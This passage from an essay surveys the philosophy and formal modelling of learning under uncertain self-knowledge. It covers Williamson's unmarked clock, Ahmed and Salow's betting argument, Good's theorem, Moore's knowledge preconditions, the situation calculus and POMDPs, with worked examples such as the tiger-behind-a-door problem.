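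In practice, Ann would not know her margin exactly. If it might be wider than it actually is, she has one more way of failing to know where the hand is, but if it might be narrower, she has a better chance of knowing. Williamson shows that when these errors are equally likely, her credence that she knows is still below one half.

Step 2 of the argument relies on a safety principle, on which a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how Williamson uses the same principle against other kinds of self-knowledge. Someone feels freezing at dawn and hot at noon, and warms up so slowly that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next. If she knows at some moment that she feels cold, then by safety she still feels cold a millisecond later. If she *always* knew when she felt cold, she would still feel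 cold at noon, but by then she feels hot. So at some moment she feels cold without being in a position to know it. Williamson applies this to every condition that people gain or lose gradually, which often includes justification. A planner who resolves to stop relying on a belief as soon as it is no longer justified may therefore miss the moment.

Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh reject the safety principle. In their example, a man drinks a glass of pure water beside a woman who has just won the lottery. She very nearly lost, and if she had, she would have poisoned the water. He could easily have been wrong about the water, yet he seems to know that it is pure. This is a good counterexample to safety as a condition on all knowledge, but it gives KK less support in Ann's case because, as Cohen notes, a condition like safety is still very reasonable for knowledge that comes from an inexact look.

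### Leaning the wrong way

Suppose Ann wants to know whether the hand is at an even position. Before she looks, her credence that the position is even is 1/2. Afterwards, she conditionalizes on what she has learned.

| True position | Positions still open | Credence in "even" after looking |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (even) | 15, 16, 17 | 1/3 |
| 17 (odd) | 16, 17, 18 | 2/3 |
| 18 (even) | 17, 18, 19 | 1/3 |

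Wherever the hand is, two of the three open positions have the wrong parity, so she always leans towards the wrong answer about whether its position is even or odd. The expectation principle doesn't detect this, because her later credence in "even" will be 1/3 or 2/3 with equal chances, which averages to her current 1/2. The principle holds for every other claim about the hand's position too. The glance would pass Huttegger's averaging test for possible cases of learning, which the faith healer case failed.

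Ann can use Reflection to spot the problem in advance. Her present credence in "even", given that her later credence in it will be 1/3, is 1, not 1/3, so she should expect her later self to lean the wrong way every time. Williamson proves a related result about a single moment. In a finite model where a person's evidence never rules out the truth and every possibility has some prior probability, her credences obey a reflection principle about her present evidence if and only if her possible bodies of evidence never partly overlap.

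Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't look now*, turn the example into a choice. Ann can buy either of two tickets for 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the hand is at an odd position, and the other pays a dollar if it is at an even position. Before looking, she values each at 50 cents and buys neither. After looking, she values one of them at 67 cents and buys it, but that ticket always loses. She can foresee all this, so she should plan not to look. If she can't help seeing the clock, she should arrange beforehand not to bet.

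The error can also grow. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Updating for Externalists* that someone in this kind of situation can become as confident of a falsehood as she likes by glancing repeatedly. Suppose a friend has set a row of unmarked clocks, each to a random even position if a rumour is true and to a random odd one if it is false. Each glance doubles Ann's odds in favour of the wrong answer. If she starts at even odds, her credence in it will be 8/9 after three clocks and 16/17, or about 0.94, after four. So she knows before she starts that four glances will give her a false belief that counts as justified under the 0.9 threshold.

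### Doubts about the example

A natural objection is that people can always tell what evidence they have. Ahmed and Salow reply that this claim conflicts with their description of the glance and is no more obvious than that description. They want to show only that "look before you leap" is not a platitude, and an open question is enough for that.

A more practical worry is how Ann can act on evidence she cannot identify. Ahmed and Salow answer with Chrysippus's dog, which came to three paths, smelled that its quarry had not taken two of them, and set off down the third. It acted rationally on a belief it did not know it had. Unlike the dog, though, Ann can presumably notice which ticket she is reaching for and infer that it is the loser. A friend who watched her could buy the other ticket and win every time.

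Ahmed and Salow describe a variant that avoids this difficulty. Suppose the hand stays visible slightly longer at odd positions, so that Ann can identify them exactly, but she cannot tell whether she has had the extra time. At an odd position her credence in "odd" will be 1, and at an even one it will be 2/3. She will buy the "odd" ticket either way, so she learns nothing from noticing her choice. Half the time she gains 40 cents and half the time she loses 60, for an average loss of 10 cents. The expectation principle fails here as well, since her later credence in "odd" will average 5/6 and her present credence is 1/2.

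Perhaps Ann should not spread her credence evenly. If she gave the middle position 0.8 and its neighbours 0.1 each, she would buy the winning ticket. Ahmed and Salow reply that, at a suitable ticket price, the problem remains whenever each neighbour gets more than 1/4. They add that Ann could have evidence for an even spread, for example if she had been made to guess the position many times and was right one time in three and never out by more than one.

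That record would fit a different kind of glance equally well. Suppose each look gives Ann a reading that is equally likely to be the true position, the one before it or the one after it. When she reads "17", she gives 16, 17 and 18 a credence of 1/3 each, as before. But now the hand is at an even position two thirds of the time when she gets this reading, so she makes about 7 cents on average if she buys the "even" ticket.

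The two versions of Ann have the same credences but opposite results, because the open positions on Williamson's clock are always centred on the true one. Her errors are therefore systematic, not random. David Christensen and Elga (2012), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, used the clock against the idea that a person's credences should match the credences she thinks rational for her. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects that an ideal agent is, on the received view, subject only to random error, so the criticism fails. This objection is a good reason to doubt that most ordinary glances work like Ann's. It does not show that none do, since she could correct a systematic error only if she could tell which three positions her glance had left open.

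### Good's theorem and the evidence it needs

I. J. Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected value, which supported running the free drug trial, seems to rule out Ann's predicament. Let a(h) be what an act a pays if h is true. If Ann chooses without looking, the best she can expect is

max over acts of Σ_h Cr(h) · a(h).

Now suppose that looking will tell her which one of the claims p₁, …, pₘ is true. She can then choose the best act for each of them, and before looking she expects

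Σ_p [ max over acts of Σ_h Cr(h & p) · a(h) ].

The second quantity is never smaller than the first. Within each pᵢ, the act she would choose after learning pᵢ does at least as well as the act that is best without looking, so choosing after learning also does at least as well when she adds up all the cases. Ahmed and Salow compare a government that can choose the best tax regime for each state with one that must impose a single regime on the whole country. The state-by-state scheme produces at least as much total income, provided that everyone lives in exactly one state.

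This proviso fails on the unmarked clock because each position belongs to three possible bodies of evidence. With the hand at 17, Ann buys the "even" ticket because it would win at 16 and 18. But if the hand were at 16 or 18, she would have different evidence and buy the "odd" ticket. She chooses the ticket that is best across 16, 17 and 18, but of those three positions she buys it only at 17, where it loses.

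The theorem also assumes that looking does not affect the events she is betting on, and that she is sure she will conditionalize and then maximise expected value. Ahmed and Salow use a lottery with 100 tickets to question whether she should maximise expected value. Most people prefer a gamble that pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 to one that pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11. But if both gambles also pay $1 million on tickets 12 to 100, most people prefer the second, which now pays $1 million for certain.

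Suppose someone with these preferences can find out for free whether the winning number is above 11. If it is, her choice makes no difference. If it isn't, both pairs of gambles offer the same choice, so in at least one pair she will be willing to take a gamble that she now rejects. When offered that pair, she has reason not to look, even though she could tell exactly what she had learned. Her preferences violate expected-utility theory, but Ahmed and Salow leave open whether the theory is right to rule them out.

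How much can go wrong with a person's evidence before looking becomes a bad idea? Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, gives an exact answer for people who take their evidence at face value. He requires three conditions:

- *Nondelusion*: the true state of the world is always among those that the evidence leaves open.
- *Knowing that you know*: if one state leaves another open, it also leaves open everything that the other leaves open.
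- *Nestedness*: the sets of open states in any two situations either do not overlap, or one contains the other.

If all three conditions hold, having the evidence is at least as good on average as having any coarser information that she could identify exactly. Geanakoplos proves that if any of them fails, she would do better in some decision with less information.

These conditions allow a good deal of imperfection. In one of his examples, a decaying ozone layer would emit gamma rays. Scientists who detected the rays would investigate and discover the decay. If there were no rays, nobody would notice their absence, and the scientists would remain unsure. Suppose they think decay and no decay equally likely, and that a remedy gains 1 if the ozone is decaying and loses 2 if it isn't. Without evidence, they would never use the remedy. If they look, they will use it only when the ozone is decaying,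 for an expected gain of 1/2. When the ozone is intact, they don't know that they don't know of any decay, so they lack negative introspection, but looking still benefits them.

The unmarked clock satisfies nondelusion and violates both of the other conditions. The variant in which Ann gets longer views of odd positions shows that "knowing that you know" (KK) is not enough to make looking safe. When the hand is at an odd position, Ann knows exactly where it is, and when it is at 16, she can rule out everything except 15, 16 and 17. Openness is transitive here, so KK holds. But 17 is open at both 16 and 18, and neither set of open positions contains the other, so the evidence is not nested.

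Geanakoplos has an even smaller example with the same structure. It has three states, with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. In the middle state a person knows where she is, and in each outer state she can rule out only the opposite one. A bet pays 1 in the middle state and loses 1 in the others. She always accepts it, because the middle state is either certain or the more likely of the two she can't rule out, but she loses 1/7 on average.

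Nestedness, a natural condition on memory, holds if a person always remembers reports in the same order, though sometimes more of them and sometimes fewer. Someone who remembers good news and forgets bad news violates it, because when only one of two reports is good, she will remember only that one, whether it came first or second. Even if she never believes anything false about the reports, there will still be decisions for which she would have done better not to hear them.

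### Trust without exact agreement

The ozone scientists violate Reflection, though they have good reason to trust their later opinions. Their later credence in decay will be either 1 or 1/2. They can work out now that if it will be 1/2, the ozone is intact. So their present credence in decay, conditional on a later credence of 1/2, is 0, whereas Reflection would require it to be 1/2.

Kevin Dorst and his co-authors defend a weaker requirement than exactly matching one's later opinion. Given that a person's later estimate of some quantity will be at least t, her present estimate of it should also be at least t. The scientists meet this requirement. They are certain that their later credence in decay will be at least 1/2, and their present credence is 1/2. Given that their later credence will be 1, their present credence is 1. The requirement allows the later self to be too modest about what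 she knows, as the scientists are when they fail to notice that there are no rays.

Ann does not meet even this requirement, since her present credence in "even" is 0 given that her later credence in it will be at least 2/3. The weaker kind of trust is more useful to a planner than Reflection, because she needs it to let her later self decide. Ahmed and Salow credit both Dorst and Geanakoplos with finding conditions weaker than Good's under which Good's theorem still holds. They add that the clock fails these conditions too, so it is no more obvious that people's observations meet them than that they meet Good's.

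### Cohen's opaque glance

Cohen thinks Williamson blames the wrong principle. In the argument against KK, "knows" can refer to what Ann knows before she looks or what she knows afterwards, and the margin of error applies only to what she learns by looking. If a truthful oracle told her that the hand was not anywhere from 0 to 16, she would know that it was not at 16 even if it was at 17.

Let e be the claim that the hand is at 16, 17 or 18, and let [e] mean "after Ann has an accurate experience of e". Cohen considers a specific principle of dynamic introspection:

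[e]Ke → K[e]Ke.

If the experience will give her knowledge of e, she knows beforehand that it will. This principle causes problems even if we don't assume KK.

1. With the hand at 17, the experience gives Ann knowledge of e.
2. By the principle, she knew beforehand that it would.
3. So she knew beforehand that it would leave her knowing that the hand is not at 15.
4. She also knew, from her margin of error, that if it left her knowing this, the hand would not be at 16.
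5. So she knew beforehand that if she had this experience, the hand would not be at 16.

But the experience was supposed to leave 16 open. Cohen concludes that dynamic introspection fails. Externalists already have reason to accept this because of cases like the tower clock.

Cohen calls the glance an opaque update because its effect depends on facts that Ann cannot check. Before she looks, all 60 positions are open. The experience of e then eliminates every position outside e, except those she could not tell apart from the true one. With the hand at 17, this leaves 16, 17 and 18. The same experience would also leave 15 if the hand were at 16, and 19 if it were at 18. Once she has looked, her knowledge does not vary across the positions that remain open, so KK holds. Before looking, she could not know which of these states of knowledge she would end up in.

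Both accounts have to explain why Ann cannot work out the hand's exact position. Before looking, she knows that the experience will give her knowledge of e only if the hand is at 17. If she kept that information and also knew that she had gained knowledge of e, she could infer that the hand is at 17. On Ahmed and Salow's description, she keeps the information but cannot tell what she has learned. In Cohen's model, she knows that she knows e, but she no longer knows that the experience gives her this knowledge only if the hand is at 17, so perfect recall fails. It seems odd that looking at a clock should make her lose knowledge of a fact about her own eyesight that she could recite while looking. Defenders of KK may still prefer this to Williamson's account, on which she can know something while being fairly sure that she does not know it.

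Ann makes the same bets on either account. With the hand at 17, she gives 16, 17 and 18 equal credence, and so buys the "even" ticket. Cohen's KK concerns the single state she is in after looking, whereas Geanakoplos's condition compares the states she might have ended up in. Cohen's account does not restore Geanakoplos's condition.

### Scepticism and the gauge that certifies itself

A sceptic can use the no miracles principle against perception in general, just as against the tower clock, because people can check their senses only by using them. The same reasoning threatens memory, since a person can check that the world did not begin five seconds ago only by relying on what she remembers. In Cohen's view, the sceptic assumes a great deal of self-knowledge and as a result must give up knowledge of everything else.

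Giving up no miracles avoids the sceptic's conclusion, but it may make knowledge too easy. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, discusses Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who relies on her car's fuel gauge without any reason to think it reliable or unreliable, though it is in fact reliable. She sees that it reads "F", concludes that the tank is full, and from these two facts concludes that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings she infers that it is always right, though she has never checked it with a dipstick. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Titelbaum shows that it does not depend on generalising from many cases. If Roxanne already knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could conclude from one reading that it is always right.

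Titelbaum's complaint is that Roxanne's investigation cannot go against the gauge. He calls an investigation of a claim p "no-lose" if three things are true of the person beginning it:

- she is not yet justified in believing p;
- she knows that she will not end up justified in believing not-p;
- she knows that if p is true, she will end up justified in believing p.

He illustrates this with a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders him to tell true stories of his conquests if he is one and to invent convincing stories if he isn't. The jester is a ladies' man and tells true stories, but it would be absurd if they justified the king in believing so, since he merely ordered favourable evidence.

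Titelbaum accepts that, apart from cases such as memory loss, anyone justified in believing that she will be justified in believing p is already justified in believing p. This principle does not rule out cases like Roxanne's, because she is justified in expecting only that if the gauge is reliable, she will be justified in believing that it is.

Looking at the clock is also a no-lose investigation for Ann in the case where she gets longer views of odd positions. She is not justified in believing "odd" now, she knows that looking will never justify her in believing "even", and she knows that if the hand is at an odd position, she will know that it is. Anyone who agrees with Titelbaum therefore has a reason to reject Ahmed and Salow's description of that case, even if it seems natural.

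Cohen blocks Roxanne's reasoning by giving up perfect recall. He compares a newspaper with two reliable reporters, Ann and Bob, whose articles are unsigned. A reader who learns something from Ann's article doesn't know exactly which event gave him that knowledge, because for all he knows, Bob wrote the article. If Roxanne likewise knows that the tank is full without knowing how she learned it, she cannot attribute that knowledge to the gauge. This is plausible for unsigned articles, but Roxanne can look at the gauge again while thinking about the tank. If she knows both that it reads "F" and that the tank is full, it follows that the reading matches the tank's level, however she learned either fact. To block this inference, one would have to deny that she knows both facts at once, which is hard to believe when she is looking at the gauge.

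### Which update to plan

Gallow's *Updating for Externalists* presents a principle called No Biased Inquiry, which says that anyone disposed to become more confident of a claim in response to some possible evidence must also be disposed to become less confident of it in response to other possible evidence. If cases like the clock are possible, this principle is inconsistent with holding both externalism about evidence and conditionalization. Bernhard Salow concluded in 2018 that we should reject externalism. Gallow recommends that externalists give up conditionalization instead.

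In 1998, Matthias Hild proposed conditionalizing instead on the fact that one has received the evidence. When the hand is at 17, Ann receives the evidence "16, 17 or 18". She would receive exactly this evidence at no other position, so by Hild's rule she should become certain that the hand is at 17. His rule agrees with conditionalizing on the evidence itself when a person's possible bodies of evidence never overlap and she can always tell which one she has. This is why textbooks seldom distinguish the two rules.

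One can compare the rules by how accurate they would make Ann's credence in "even". Its inaccuracy is the square of its distance from 1 if the hand is at an even position, and from 0 if it isn't. If Ann never looks, her inaccuracy will be 0.25. If she conditionalizes on her evidence, her credence will always be off by 2/3, so her inaccuracy will be about 0.44. If she follows Hild's rule, her inaccuracy will be 0. According to Ahmed and Salow, Aaron Bronfman and Miriam Schoenfield have both argued that conditionalization does not maximise accuracy in such cases. Schoenfield shows that the rule with the highest expected accuracy uses the fact that one has learned something.

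Ann cannot knowingly carry out Hild's rule, because it requires her to be certain of 17 on one body of evidence and of 18 on another, and she cannot tell which she has. Even the best rule for someone who follows it perfectly may be a poor plan for someone who doesn't. Gallow therefore evaluates a person's dispositions to learn by the accuracy she can expect from them, allowing for the chance that she will respond to evidence she does not have. Isaacs and Russell (2023), in *Updating Without Evidence*, take the same approach to people who are unreliable at carrying out plans about what to believe. They find that in some cases the most accurate plan does not involve conditionalizing on any information.

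Suppose Ann adopts a separate response for each body of evidence but sometimes slips. She has a chance s of giving the response meant for the position just before the true one, and the same chance of giving the one meant for the position just after. When she gives the response meant for 17, the hand is at 16, 17 or 18 with probabilities s, 1 − 2s and s, so her response should contain those credences. If she never slips, she should be certain of 17, as Hild's rule requires. If s is 1/3, she should spread her credence evenly over the three positions, and she will make money from the tickets because her glance works like a random reading.

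Ann loses every bet in the original example because she responds to each position in the same way every time, yet spreads her credence as though she often made mistakes. If she could choose her own dispositions, she would never choose that combination. Giving the middle position a credence of 1/2 and its neighbours 1/4 each would be enough to make her credence that the position is even 1/2, leaving her no worse off than if she had not looked.

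Even if she cannot change how she responds, she can choose which decisions to base on the glance. Suppose the tickets are on whether the hand is between 0 and 29 or between 30 and 59. At every position, including 29 and 30, at least two of the three open positions are in the correct half. She will therefore buy the winning ticket and make 40 cents every time, so she should look before making this bet.

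Ahmed and Salow replace Good's advice with a principle called Conditionality, which says to make your act depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can do so freely, whether or not you learn the answer. If a computer could detect the hand's exact position, Ann could program it to buy the "even" ticket at even positions and the "odd" ticket at odd ones. She would gain 40 cents each time without finding out where the hand was, whereas looking for herself would cost her 60 cents.

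## Planning over one's own future beliefs

Few plans include a device like Ann's computer, so a planner usually has to know the relevant fact herself by the time she acts on it. Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, studied this requirement with the example of a locked safe. Any able-bodied man can make the movements that would open it. But if he does not know the combination, he cannot open the safe by following the plan "dial the combination", even if he knows that dialing it would work. If he has a piece of paper with the combination on it, he can plan to read the paper and then dial.

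### Knowing that one will know what to do

Almost all planning programs of the time assumed complete knowledge of everything relevant to the task. One way to drop this assumption is to give each action its own knowledge precondition. For example, dialling requires knowing the combination, and telephoning requires knowing the number. Moore thought that such a list missed what the cases have in common, which is that a person has to know *which* action will achieve the goal. Someone who doesn't know the combination can carry out "dial 11-22-33" but not "dial the combination", because the second describes the action in terms of something he doesn't know. A robot has the same difficulty if someone tells it to move her favourite block back to its original position and it doesn't know which block or position she means.

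An earlier proposal by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes required only that the man be able to carry out an action that would in fact open the safe. Moore found this too weak because, if the combination is 11-22-33, anyone who knows how to dial can dial it and so would count as able to open the safe.

Moore's own definition of what a person can achieve starts with single actions and builds up to longer plans.

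- A person can achieve a goal by a single action if he knows which action it is and knows that doing it will achieve the goal.
- He can achieve a goal by doing A and then B if, by doing A, he can bring it about that he can achieve the goal by doing B.
- He can achieve a goal by a step of the form "if P, do A, otherwise do B" if he knows at that step whether P is true and can achieve the goal by the action that applies.

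The man with the paper needs to know what to do first, and that at each later step he will know what to do next. He doesn't need to know at the start which numbers he will dial.

To illustrate this second condition, suppose the safe opens with a single number. The man knows that it is 11, 22 or 33 and that the paper shows the right one. For all he knows, he could be in any of three situations, one for each number. In each, reading the paper would rule out the other two, so he knows now that he will know the number once he reads the paper.

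Now suppose he cannot rule out that the owner changed the number from 11 to 22 and left the old paper behind. This adds a fourth situation, in which the paper shows 11 and the safe opens at 22. If the paper shows 33, he will know the number as soon as he reads it, because the paper shows 33 in only one of the four situations. But he cannot know beforehand that reading the paper will tell him the number, since it might show 11, and then the number could be either 11 or 22. By Moore's definition, he cannot open the safe by reading and then dialling, although he would succeed if he tried. He can repair the plan by adding a step in which he dials 22 if the paper shows 11 and that number fails.

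Lobo, Mendez and Taylor, in *Knowledge and the Action Description Language A*, build this difference into how a planner represents its forecasts. Two agents want to go outside without getting wet, and neither knows whether it will be raining. The first expects to end up with a single body of knowledge that leaves the question open, so it can't plan to dress for the weather. The second can, because it expects to end up with one of two bodies of knowledge, one in which it knows it is raining and one in which it knows it isn't.

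In their main example, a robot has to replace the bulb in a halogen lamp. If the lamp is on when it screws in the new bulb, the heat will burn out its circuits. The robot does not know whether the lamp is on, so no fixed list of actions is safe. It can plan to check the switch, turn it off if it is on, and then change the bulb. A check may not settle the question, though. In another example, a robot wakes up in a room and can see whether the door is open only if it is facing the door. It has to plan for three results: it sees an open door, it sees a closed door, or it learns only that it is facing the wrong way.

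### How sensing changes what a planner knows

Moore worked within the situation calculus, a logical language devised by McCarthy. Each situation is a snapshot of the world, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. A person knows whatever is true in every situation that he cannot rule out. Doing action a replaces each of these situations, s, with do(a, s). If the action involves sensing, the person then rules out every situation in which he would have received a different result.

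Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues, in *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, write the rule as

B(s″, do(a, s)) ≡ ∃s′ [B(s′, s) & s″ = do(a, s′) & (SF(a, s′) ≡ SF(a, s))].

Here B(s′, s) means that in situation s the agent considers s′ possible, and SF(a, s) means that the sensor for action a reads "yes" in s. For instance, a robot knows that it is in room 2 but does not know whether the light in room 1 is on. When it walks into room 1, both situations it considers possible change in the same way, and it still does not know whether the light is on. When it then checks its light sensor and gets a "yes", it drops the situation in which the room is dark.

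The rule also determines what the agent will not learn from an action. Without this, a planner could not tell that if it walked into room 1 without checking the sensor, it would still not know the state of the light.

Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, uses a newer version of the calculus in which the rule becomes a single equivalence. If [a]α means that α holds after action a, then [a]Kα is true if and only if

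- SF(a) is true and K(SF(a) → [a]α), or
- SF(a) is false and K(not-SF(a) → [a]α).

The agent will know α after the action if and only if it knew beforehand that α would then hold, given the reading it in fact gets. The left-to-right direction is the no miracles principle, and the converse is perfect recall. Belle's logic also guarantees positive and negative introspection after every sequence of actions. So such a planner has all the self-knowledge that Cohen and Williamson doubt people have, and the calculus rules out a visitor who learns the time from a clock she did not know was working.

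Planning relies on each of these principles. Without perfect recall, the man could read "33" and no longer know that the paper shows the number of the safe. Moore makes a similar point with litmus paper. To find out whether a solution is acid, a person must know how the litmus's colour depends on acidity, see what colour it is, and know that the test has taken place. Someone who comes in later and sees a red strip on the table learns nothing about the solution. Knowing that the test has taken place belongs to dynamic introspection, since it concerns how the person came by her knowledge.

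Introspection at a single moment matters when a plan branches on what the agent knows, as in "if you know the number, dial it; otherwise read the paper". The agent can follow this plan only if he can tell which branch applies, so he needs negative introspection: when he doesn't know the number, he must know that he doesn't. This fails if he is sure of a wrong number, because he then thinks he knows it.

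### When a formal agent mispredicts its own beliefs

The basic rule fails when an observation contradicts what the agent believes. If an agent is sure that a light is off and its sensor shows that it is on, the agent rules out every situation it had considered possible. With no situations left, every claim is trivially true in all of them, so the agent counts as believing everything. Shapiro and colleagues avoid this by ranking situations by plausibility. The agent believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible situations that remain, so after a surprising reading it falls back on the next most plausible ones. It can also work out afterwards that it used to believe, wrongly, that the light was off.

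While developing this system, they tried letting each reading change the ranking as well, and found that this produced false forecasts. Suppose a robot considers two situations possible, one with the light on and one with it off. It thinks the second is more plausible, but the light is actually on. In one natural scheme, the new ranking in each situation favours situations that agree with the reading the robot would get there. After sensing, the robot then has different beliefs in the two situations. Introspection fails because the robot still considers both situations possible and so cannot tell what it believes.

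A second scheme, which Shapiro and colleagues attribute in essence to Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern, uses the actual reading to change the ranking in every situation at once. This restores introspection. Because the actual reading will be "on", in both situations the robot ends up believing that the light is on, even in the one where it is off, which the robot now considers most plausible. Before sensing, therefore, the robot believes that the light is off and that it will believe the light is on once it has checked.

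A robot with such beliefs would make absurd plans. With the halogen lamp, for example, it might believe that the switch was off and still prepare to find it on. The error is using the actual reading, which the robot does not have yet, to work out what it would believe in a situation where the reading would be different. A good forecast has to match each possible situation with the reading the robot would get there and the beliefs it would then hold.

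Shapiro and colleagues therefore keep the ranking fixed and let sensing only remove situations. Their agent forecasts its beliefs correctly, but it can never readmit a situation it has removed. In *Belief change with noisy sensing in the situation calculus*, Ma, Liu and Miller (2012) show how one false reading can then lead an agent to rule out every situation. A robot is in room 1, and the lights in both rooms are off. It thinks it is probably in room 2 with both lights on, and ranks the true situation second. A faulty light sensor reads "on", so the robot removes the true situation. When an accurate sensor then indicates that it is in room 1, it has no situations left.

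Ma and colleagues keep every situation and lower the rank of those that conflict with a reading, so the robot can recover from an inaccurate reading. They prove that if some series of accurate readings would identify the true situation, a robot that keeps repeating the series will in the long run have correct beliefs at least as often as every reading in the series is accurate at once. With three readings, each accurate 90% of the time, this is 73% of the time.

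They also claim that their system avoids the problem of false forecasts, but this is doubtful. Their system gives each situation a single rank, which depends on whether the situation fits the sensor's actual reading. The robot's later beliefs would then seem to follow the actual reading in every situation, which is the pattern Shapiro and colleagues objected to.

### Belief states

When sensors make mistakes, it is more natural to give each situation a probability than a rank. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies a set of states, a set of actions with their rewards and costs, and two tables of probabilities. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into s′, and O(o | s′, a) is the probability of making observation o when a has led to s′. The planner cannot see which state she is in, so she holds a belief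 state b, a probability distribution over the states. After doing a and observing o, her new belief state is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / Pr(o | b, a).

The sum carries each state forward through the action, as in the situation calculus. The factor O then weights each resulting state by how well it fits the observation, whereas the situation calculus would either keep the state or remove it. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the action changes nothing in the world, the formula is the same as conditionalization.

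The planner uses this formula before she has observed anything. For each action she might take and each observation she might then make, she computes the belief state she would have and how much it would be worth to her. The value of a belief state is

V(b) = max over a of [ R(b, a) + Σ_o Pr(o | b, a) · V(b′) ],

where R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward and b′ is the belief state that would follow from a and o. The plan assigns an action to every belief state she could reach, so what she predicts is her own future opinion. She does not have to remember her individual observations, because the belief state contains everything in them that bears on what to do.

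### The tiger behind one of two doors

In a standard example, a woman faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. At the start, each door is equally likely to hide the tiger. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. She can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 each time. When she listens, she hears the tiger behind the correct door with probability 0.85 and behind the wrong one with probability 0.15. In the version used here, the problem ends when she opens a door.

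Opening a door immediately has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100, or −45. If she hears the tiger on the left, her credence that it is there rises to 0.85. A second sound from the left raises it to 0.97, and a third to 0.995. Each sound multiplies the odds in favour of its side by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, so a sound from the right exactly cancels one from the left. Her credence therefore depends only on the lead, the number of sounds from one side minus the number from the other.

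Suppose she decides to open the opposite door as soon as one side has a lead of k. The probability that this door is safe is

c = 0.85^k / (0.85^k + 0.15^k).

Each sound increases the lead of the tiger's true side by 0.85 − 0.15, or 0.7, on average. When she stops, the lead is k with probability c and −k otherwise, so it averages k(2c − 1). She therefore listens k(2c − 1)/0.7 times on average, and the plan is worth 10c − 100(1 − c) minus this average number of listens.

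| Lead at which she opens | Chance that the door is safe | Average number of sounds | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 1.0 | −7.50 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.7 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 4.2 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 5.7 | 4.19 |

She should wait for a lead of three. A lead of two leaves too high a risk of meeting the tiger, and a fourth sound is not worth waiting for.

With this plan, she knows before hearing anything that when she opens a door, her credence that it is safe will be about 0.995, but she doesn't know which door it will be. There is a 62% chance that she will open it after exactly three sounds and an 85% chance that she will need no more than five. Moore and Levesque would not accept this as a plan by which she can get the prize, because she does not know that it will succeed. No plan would meet their requirement here, since even a hundred matching sounds could all be wrong.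 A solution to the POMDP only has to be the plan with the highest expected value.

The calculation also shows why a fixed threshold for justified belief is a poor guide to when to act. At a lead of two, her credence of 0.97 is well above 0.9, so she has a justified belief about where the tiger is. Opening the door is then worth 6.68, but listening again and continuing with the plan is worth 7.84. She should listen again even though there is a 17% chance that the next sound will come from the other side, lowering her credence to 0.85 and ending her justified belief. At a lead of three, she should open the door, which is worth 9.40, compared with 8.58 for listening again. If listening were free, it would never lower her expected payoff, by Good's theorem, because she can always tell what she has heard.

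### The cost of being wrong about one's own hearing

The probability of 0.85 is a claim about the planner herself. Suppose her hearing is actually right only 70% of the time. She will still open a door when one side has a lead of three, and she will still have a credence of 0.995 that it is safe, but it will be safe only 92.7% of the time. She will also hear more conflicting sounds, so she will have to listen 6.4 times on average. She values the plan at 5.16, but its actual expected value is about −4.4.

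Only part of this loss comes from choosing the wrong plan, because with such poor hearing even the best plan of this kind, waiting for a lead of four, is worth about −2.9. But if she were free to leave both doors shut and go home, she would do so without listening at all if she knew how poor her hearing was. Her mistake about her hearing would then account for the full loss of 4.4.

Underestimating her hearing would be less serious. If it is right 95% of the time and she still assumes 85%, she waits for a lead of three, which is worth 6.65. Waiting for a lead of two would be worth 7.49, so she loses less than one unit.

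She may be able to notice that something is wrong. If her hearing is right 85% of the time, two successive sounds will agree about 75% of the time. If it is right only 70% of the time, they will agree 58% of the time. One or two encounters with tigers would not be enough to tell these rates apart, but a long record would. The standard update does not use this clue, because the accuracy of her hearing is fixed in the table O.

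A planner who is unsure of her hearing can treat its accuracy as part of the unknown state. If she thinks 70% and 85% equally likely, three matching sounds in a row raise her credence only to 0.969. With four sounds from one side and one from the other, the lead is still three, but her credence is 0.961 because the disagreement suggests that her hearing is poor. Waiting for a lead of three is now worth 0.36, and waiting for a lead of four is worth 0.63, so she should be more cautious. This protects her only against the possibilities she has thought of, and her model would still leave out the truth if her hearing were right 60% of the time.

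### Other things the calculation takes for granted

The tiger problem assumes that the planner will not forget what she has heard. Suppose she remembers only the last three sounds and opens a door when all three agree. This rule is worth 4.55, while the similar rule of waiting for a lead of three is worth 5.16. The three matching sounds may follow several from the other side that she has forgotten, in which case the door is less safe than it seems. Lobo and colleagues state a similar assumption explicitly. Their agents are ideal and lose knowledge only through actions with unpredictable effects, such as tossing a coin, so their language cannot represent an agent with a limited memory.

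The planner must also update exactly as the formula requires. Many people give too little weight to evidence against what they have started to believe. Suppose she never lets a sound from one side cancel one from the other, and opens a door as soon as she has heard three sounds in total from the same side. The door is safe 97.3% of the time, and the plan is worth 3.59. If she foresees this habit but can't break it, she can decide to wait for four sounds from the same side. That raises the value to 3.99, so she recovers part of the loss by accurately predicting her own bias.

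The assumption that observations are transparent is harder to drop. A POMDP allows observations to be wrong about the world to any degree. An agent may hear the tiger on the left when it is on the right, or hear a sound so faint that she learns almost nothing from it. But she must always be able to tell which observation she has made, because she has to look up how it changes her beliefs. Ann's glance at the unmarked clock, as Williamson describes it, does not meet this requirement. A planner that relies on a POMDP cannot represent the possibility that it will be unable to tell what it has learned.

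Finally, the planner assumes she will carry out whatever action the plan assigns to her later belief state, so she is never uncertain about her own actions.

### Predicting beliefs about things out of sight

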